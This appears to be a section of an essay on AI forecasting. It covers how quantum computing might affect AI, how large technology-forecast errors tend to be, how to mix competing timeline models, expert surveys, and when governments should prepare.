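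Even after a quantum computer simulated a material correctly, putting that material to use could take years. If the computer identified a better chip material in 2032, chemists needed three years to make and test it, and manufacturers then needed five years to build a factory around it, the material would reach AI training in about 2040. Better batteries could come sooner, but they would affect AI mainly through electricity, which is still a small part of the cost of a calculation.

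Quantum computers could also produce training data, as Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum laboratory, argue in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). Chemistry models learn from calculated examples and can be no more accurate than them. A quantum computer could supply more accurate ones, including for conditions that are extremely expensive to create in a laboratory, such as the plasma inside a fusion reactor.

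Quantum computers would produce little data at first. If one accurate calculation needs a billion Toffoli gates at 15 microseconds each, it takes a little over four hours, and one machine can finish about 2,100 a year. A machine 100 to 1,000 times slower would finish between two and 21. These results could be valuable for a specialised chemistry model, which might use them within months, but they are few compared with the trillions of tokens a language model trains on. Such data could start to matter in the early 2030s, and would affect general AI mostly by speeding up science.

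Ordinary AI may also solve many of these problems first. The Quantum Frontiers keynote raises this possibility and notes that classical methods in chemistry are improving rapidly, mostly through better algorithms. For now, a shortage of training data limits AI on the hardest materials. Quantum computers could provide that data, so they might help AI models while losing customers to them.

Spiropulu and Neven make a more ambitious claim about AI itself, arguing that an AI able to use a quantum computer for optimisation would be more useful than one that could not. They count at least seventy algorithms for which quantum computers scale better than classical ones, and expect many more. Neven's employer has a commercial interest in this vision, though the argument doesn't depend on it. Its weak point is that an algorithm that scales better may finish sooner only on very large problems, which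 is why the crossover points in the previous section were so high. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their sceptical conclusion about neural networks could change if fast photonic machines, which compute with light, and practical quantum memory both arrived.

### What to put in a forecast

Before 2035, forecasters can treat the chance that quantum computers greatly change AI training as close to zero, because the machines will be too small and too few. For 2035 to 2045, a rough estimate is 2%. This is the product of three rough judgements: an 80% chance of machines with thousands of logical qubits by 2040, a 5% chance that someone finds an algorithm that speeds up a central part of training even after counting the time to load data and read out results, and a 50% chance that such an algorithm would then be cheap enough to use by 2045.

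By this calculation, if a quantum computer broke a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the first chance would rise to 100% but the total only to 2.5%. A carefully checked estimate for a real training task, with a crossover no larger than today's leading models, might raise the second chance to 50% and the total to 20%. Such an estimate could appear at any time, because it needs no new hardware and AI systems already prove hard theorems about quantum algorithms.

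Quantum computers are more likely to help find better chip materials than to train AI models, but any gains from those materials belong in the price-performance trend. A forecaster could add them to the high case for chips after 2040, when a material found in the early 2030s might first reach production.

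## How forecasters allow for their own model being wrong

The 2% chance for quantum computers allows for something the main forecast leaves out. A forecast that assumes transformers, silicon chips and growing budgets needs much larger allowances, because any of these assumptions could stop being true within fifteen years. The simplest way to set an allowance is to look at how far earlier technology forecasts missed and expect new ones to miss by about as much.

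### How errors grow with distance

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and tested six formulas on them. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the data available at the time, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, proposed for aircraft in 1936, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

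Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The most flexible formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. For all the others, errors grew steadily the further ahead they forecast. Using data up to 2009, the team expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and about 28 times the bottom for 2030.

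Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this kind of test into a formula. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random surprise, and that later years do not undo the surprises. The typical error (one standard deviation) in a forecast τ years ahead is then

K × √{ [ (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ ] / (1 + θ²) }

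K measures how much the yearly changes vary around their average, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate that average, and θ is how strongly one year's surprise carries over into the next. The term τ accounts for the accumulation of yearly surprises, and τ²/m accounts for error in the estimated average. A longer record reduces only the error in the estimated average.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 past forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. With θ, the carry-over between years, set to 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at nearly every forecast horizon. With no carry-over, it predicted only about half the squared error.

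The formula can put a range on the price-performance of Nvidia's chips, which improved 49% a year from 2016 to 2025. This gives m = 9, and the logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.40 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly fall. That makes K about 0.32, in the middle of their figures for transistors, memory chips and hard disks (0.24 to 0.38).

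| Years ahead | Gain if the trend continues | Typical error | Range that should hold about two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2× | a factor of 1.8 | 1.2× to 4.1× |
| 5 | 7.3× | a factor of 3.2 | 2.3× to 24× |
| 10 | 54× | a factor of 7.2 | 7.5× to 390× |
| 15 | 400× | a factor of 15 | 26× to 6,000× |

Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate, given earlier, implies a ten-year gain of between 22-fold and 160-fold. The range in the table is much wider because it also allows for future surprises. How much this uncertainty affects a forecast date depends on what else is growing. A sevenfold shortfall in chips delays the date by about ten months if effective compute grows 11.25× a year, but by five years if chips are the only thing improving.

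Ordinary processors show how wrong such a forecast can be when a trend breaks. Their performance per dollar rose 57% a year from 2000 to 2005. Clock speeds then stalled, and from 2015 to 2022 the rate was 3% a year. If a forecaster had extended the early rate for ten years and progress had run at the later rate from the start, the forecast would have been too high by a factor of almost 70. With only five years of data, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 13, which implies a chance of a little under 10% of a miss that large.

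Sarma and colleagues note that chipmakers used Moore's law as a baseline for shared roadmaps, and that Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A shared target helps companies time their research and investment, but it did not prevent the stall because it could not stop current from leaking through smaller transistors.

The formula probably understates the risk that a trend will break. Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They left out 13 others, including nuclear power, whose cost in their data rose about 14% a year. Official and expert forecasts did no better on nuclear power, underestimating its cost in the United States by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The results did not depend much on which datasets Farmer and Lafond removed, but over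 the longest forecast periods progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because they give the same curve while total production grows exponentially, as Nagy and colleagues found it did for almost every technology. They give different forecasts only when production stops growing exponentially, as may happen with AI chips around 2030.

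The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5× a year and their price-performance grows 1.49×, so under Wright's law, price-performance improves by about 35% each time the total computing power ever produced doubles. If yearly sales stayed at today's level for a decade, that total would grow about tenfold and price-performance would grow only 2.7-fold, compared with 54-fold under Moore's law. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, since chipmakers also learn from making phone and laptop chips, but we can't yet tell from AI-chip data which law is right.

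### Mixing models that disagree

A forecaster who cannot choose between two models can give each a weight and add up their probabilities:

P(by year T) = w × P₁(T) + (1 − w) × P₂(T)

Cotra used six anchors to allow for her own model being wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that people disagree strongly about whether the time-horizon trend will steepen, and that this disagreement alone can produce "vastly different predictions". Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now uses coding uplift and revenue alongside time horizons.

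Mixing models helps only if they can fail separately. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's study, found that forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have reduced the error very little. The AI Futures Project's three methods have a similar weakness because they all set a requirement in effective compute. If effective compute stopped predicting ability, all three would fail.

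A mixture is more useful when its models disagree about the architecture. Suppose a trend model assumes that transformers are enough for AI to do most desk work. It gives a 10% chance of this by 2030, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2039, with the wait from the start of 2027 following a log-normal curve. A second model assumes that the work needs a successor to the transformer. It uses the waiting-time formula for a nine-year-old architecture and adds four years for laboratories to scale up the successor. These inputs are illustrative but close to figures discussed in earlier sections.

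| Weight on the trend model | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2033 | 2039 |
| 80% | 2033 | 2044 |
| 60% | 2034 | 2058 |
| 40% | 2035 | 2076 |
| 0% | 2040 | 2112 |

Reducing the weight on the trend model from 100% to 60% delays the median by about a year and a half and the 90% date by nineteen years. The trend model's cumulative probability rises steeply around 2033, so the lower weight delays the median only slightly. By the mid-2040s the trend model's cumulative probability is close to 100%, so the combined forecast can reach 90% only as the second model's probability slowly rises.

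The 90% date also depends heavily on details of the second model. If the successor has to be as big a change as deep learning, which is about sixteen years old by Alexander's dating, the 60% mixture has a median of 2035 and a 90% date of 2079. Two forecasters can therefore publish nearly the same median while disagreeing completely about whether transformers are enough.

The method's weakness is that no experiment gives the weights, including the 60%. The AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents doubted current approaches, would suggest a much lower figure, while the last three years of progress suggest a higher one.

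### Room for approaches nobody has thought of

A mixture covers only the models that somebody has written down, so Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. If a forecaster takes 10% from the 60% mixture above and assigns it to "not within any foreseeable time", the median date moves by only nine months, to early 2035. But the chance of success never reaches 90%, so the forecast no longer has a 90% date.

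Surprises can also make progress faster than forecast. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. On a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 30% or less. In September 2026 AI produced a proof for the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A forecaster who reserved probability only for slower progress would have missed this, so the reserve should also cover unexpectedly early dates. Its size is a guess for both early and late dates.

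Waiting-time priors replace part of the guess with a rule that estimates how long something will last from how long it has already lasted. Forecasters can apply the rule to trends as well as architectures. Under this rule, the six-decade growth in price-performance has about an 82% chance of continuing to 2040. The chance is 43% for the ten-year trend behind the DeepMind estimate of spending growth, and 17% for the faster growth in AI capabilities that began in April 2024.

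This rule can be too cautious about young trends. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews his own forecasts from early 2025, when the faster trend was less than a year old. The waiting-time rule would have given that trend about a one-in-three chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Todd was unsure whether it would last, so he often put his numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and about half of his early numbers were too low. One outcome with a one-in-three chance is weak evidence against the rule, but it illustrates how the rule can make forecasts too low when a new trend is real.

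Forecasters also allow for error by choosing a long-tailed distribution, which leaves some probability on very late dates. In 2024, Yann LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, but that the distribution had a long tail. The waiting-time formula has a tail long enough to make the average wait infinite, so forecasters who use it have to report a median or the probability by a given date.

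Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution for the errors, which has a milder tail but still gives large misses more probability than a bell curve does. They use it because K is estimated from a few years of data. In the price-performance example, the chance that a dollar buys no more calculation in ten years than today is about 4%, compared with 2% under a bell curve. They found little sign of tails heavier than this, but their tests stop at 20 years, and nobody can check the far tail of an AI forecast in time for the answer to be useful.

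### Forecasts that hold only if nothing replaces the transformer

Some forecasters avoid the problem by making their forecasts conditional. Epoch AI's Direct Approach applies if autoregressive models stay dominant, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's dates apply until AI starts a self-sustaining acceleration. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that today's investment and scaling continue. They accept that another "AI winter" is plausible, for example after a technical plateau or a credit squeeze, but do not examine that case.

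Stating the condition is honest and makes the forecast easier to test, but the date can mislead when people repeat it without the condition. In the mixture above, the trend model gives a 50% chance by 2033 if transformers are enough. With a 60% chance that they are, the overall chance is 37%, of which 7 points come from the successor model. To use a conditional forecast for a decision, somebody has to estimate the probability of the condition, and the forecaster who left it out was often in the best position to do so.

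Conditional questions, of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", are also harder to answer well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these.

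The article also separates conditional forecasts from causal ones. Suppose a forecaster asks how capable AI will be in 2035 if no new architecture replaces the transformer. There might be no replacement because transformers kept improving and nobody needed one, or because AI funding collapsed and the search stopped. The conditional forecast averages over both cases, so it does not show what would happen if a government or company deliberately kept to transformers.

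### Scenarios without probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In them, AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present pace or accelerates. The scenarios come without probabilities and are meant to get governments to prepare for more than one future.

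Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners approach AI forecasts much as military planners approach a possible war over Taiwan. Military planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for events that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not had enough preparation. In exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations for such preparation varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

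The main weakness of a scenario without a probability is that it cannot turn out to be wrong. Readers given four scenarios may treat them as equally likely or settle on the middle ones, although nothing in the set supports either choice. Recent evidence does favour some over others. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has fallen from seven months to 3.6, which points towards acceleration so far. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so they leave out the period when a new architecture or a halt in spending growth would matter most.

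More detailed scenarios are easier to check. AI 2027, published by Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, follows one fast path to superhuman AI, with figures along the way. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's overall pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. But the first eighteen months were the least unusual part of the story, so their accuracy is weaker evidence for the later parts.

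### How experts spread their dates

Sarma and colleagues sort experts into camps, which correspond roughly to different models in a mixture. People who think scaling is enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who expect a paradigm shift give dates from the mid-2030s to the 2050s or later, depending on how large a shift they think is necessary. Another group doubts that AGI would transform the economy quickly, whenever it arrives, and expects the transformation in the 2040s or later.

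Forecasts as a whole have moved earlier. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. One reason for caution is an older study of 95 predictions, which found that experts tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction. Their predictions also looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

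The wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecast. In the large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. That is as large as the 13-year shift that many commentators took as a sign of fast progress, so a survey date means little without the exact question.

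The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more clearly doubted a model's structure. When Hadshar ran Cotra's model on their inputs, it gave a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100. But when asked directly about economic growth above 15% in a year by 2100, roughly what such AI might cause, they gave a median of 2.75%. The subject experts gave 19%.

The two questions differ, because Cotra's model estimates when the compute becomes affordable and does not cover economic effects. Still, if transformative AI were certain to cause growth that fast, the superforecasters' answers would imply at most about a 5% chance that the model is right. For this reason, Hadshar warns against reading the model's output as their real view. Distrusting a model is reasonable, but a probability that low requires strong evidence against it, and the same group's forecasts of the model's inputs soon proved too cautious.

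### Whether to trust a trend model

Supporters of trend models argue that the models' forecasts can be checked and have been more accurate than people's judgement. Farmer and Lafond make the first point about technology in general. They say that expert opinion is open to bias, herding and vested interests, and that its accuracy is hard to assess, whereas anyone can measure the errors of a simple extrapolation. They recommend using both expert opinion and extrapolation.

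Todd's review gives recent evidence for the second point. It covers forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025. On most questions, AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
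| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

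Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. He attributes his own misses partly to doubting the faster trend, and partly to forgetting that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

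This is good evidence for extending recent trends over a year or two. It is much weaker evidence about 2040, because all twenty questions fell within one unusually fast period in which laboratories kept using the transformer, budgets kept growing and chips kept improving. Nearly all the misses also went in the same direction, so the questions are closer to one test than to twenty independent ones.

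Critics object more to the exactness of the results than to extrapolation. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project explained why Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new models and METR's revised measurements. He had also cut the length of task that an automated coder must complete with 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

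The first change came from data, and anyone can reproduce it. The second was a judgement to divide the model's target by three, which makes the forecast about six months earlier at a four-month doubling time. A reader who sees only "mid-2028" cannot tell how much each change contributed. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing both, since many forecasters publish neither.

Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median "may not be very informative for decision-making". The price-performance example supports this at fifteen years, where the range spans a factor of more than 200, but not at two years.

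Sarma and colleagues grade the evidence by how robust it is. They rate the trends in compute and investment as highly robust, along with the general movement towards earlier forecast dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium and specific dates as low. These ratings seem about right, but a trend counts as robust when several sources measure it consistently, and those measurements can all stop being useful at once.

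Forecasts also affect the technology they describe. Predictions of early dates attract money and staff, which can bring the technology forward, and pessimistic predictions can do the opposite. Sarma and colleagues expect laboratories and forecasters to make correlated mistakes because the two groups share friends and incentives.

### Acting before anyone knows the date

A government or company has to decide when to prepare without knowing which model is right. Preparing too late can be much worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues list possible results of late preparation, including dangerous abilities being released without safeguards and countries falling behind better-prepared rivals. If transformative AI does not come until 2050, a country that began building testing laboratories and hiring technical staff in the 2020s will mostly have bought useful things earlier than it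 needed them.

Preparing now is worthwhile if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds its cost. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is a 5% chance. The trend model above gives 10% by the start of 2030 and the 60% mixture gives 6%. Both exceed the threshold, so the dispute about architectures does not affect this decision. If the loss is five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and neither forecast reaches it by then.

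The rule is easy to abuse, because someone who sets the loss at a thousand times the cost can justify almost any spending with a 0.1% chance of that loss. Sarma and colleagues also point out that preparing too early does real harm that is hard to see. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers and delay defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research they prevent. These harms are spread over many people and a long time, whereas a failure to prepare has obvious victims.

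Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for actions that are useful on any timeline and under any architecture, such as hiring government experts who understand AI, building facilities to test AI systems, and setting up forums for international coordination. A testing laboratory would still be useful if the next leading model were not a transformer, although it would need new tests. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict safety requirements within a few years or a decision to wait and see on jobs. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers who choose these policies to state which timeline they are assuming and when they will reconsider.

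They also time different policies by different kinds of evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrations of what AI can do, since a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting wastes years of training and construction. Help for workers can be based on measured effects on jobs and wages.

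Planners can agree in advance on triggers for reconsidering their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers, AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise assumptions that depend on slow progress. The first may be close. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, and at the present doubling time AI would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about May 2027. That forecast is for a 50% success rate, which is some way short of doing such projects reliably.

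Policy triggers have a poor record when nobody has agreed what to do once they are met. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend regular reviews of several indicators rather than automatic responses, since people will dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it. Even regular reviews may be too slow under the shortest timelines. Retraining and unemployment insurance programmes take years to legislate and set up, so a government that started them only after job losses appeared would have little ready when workers most needed help.
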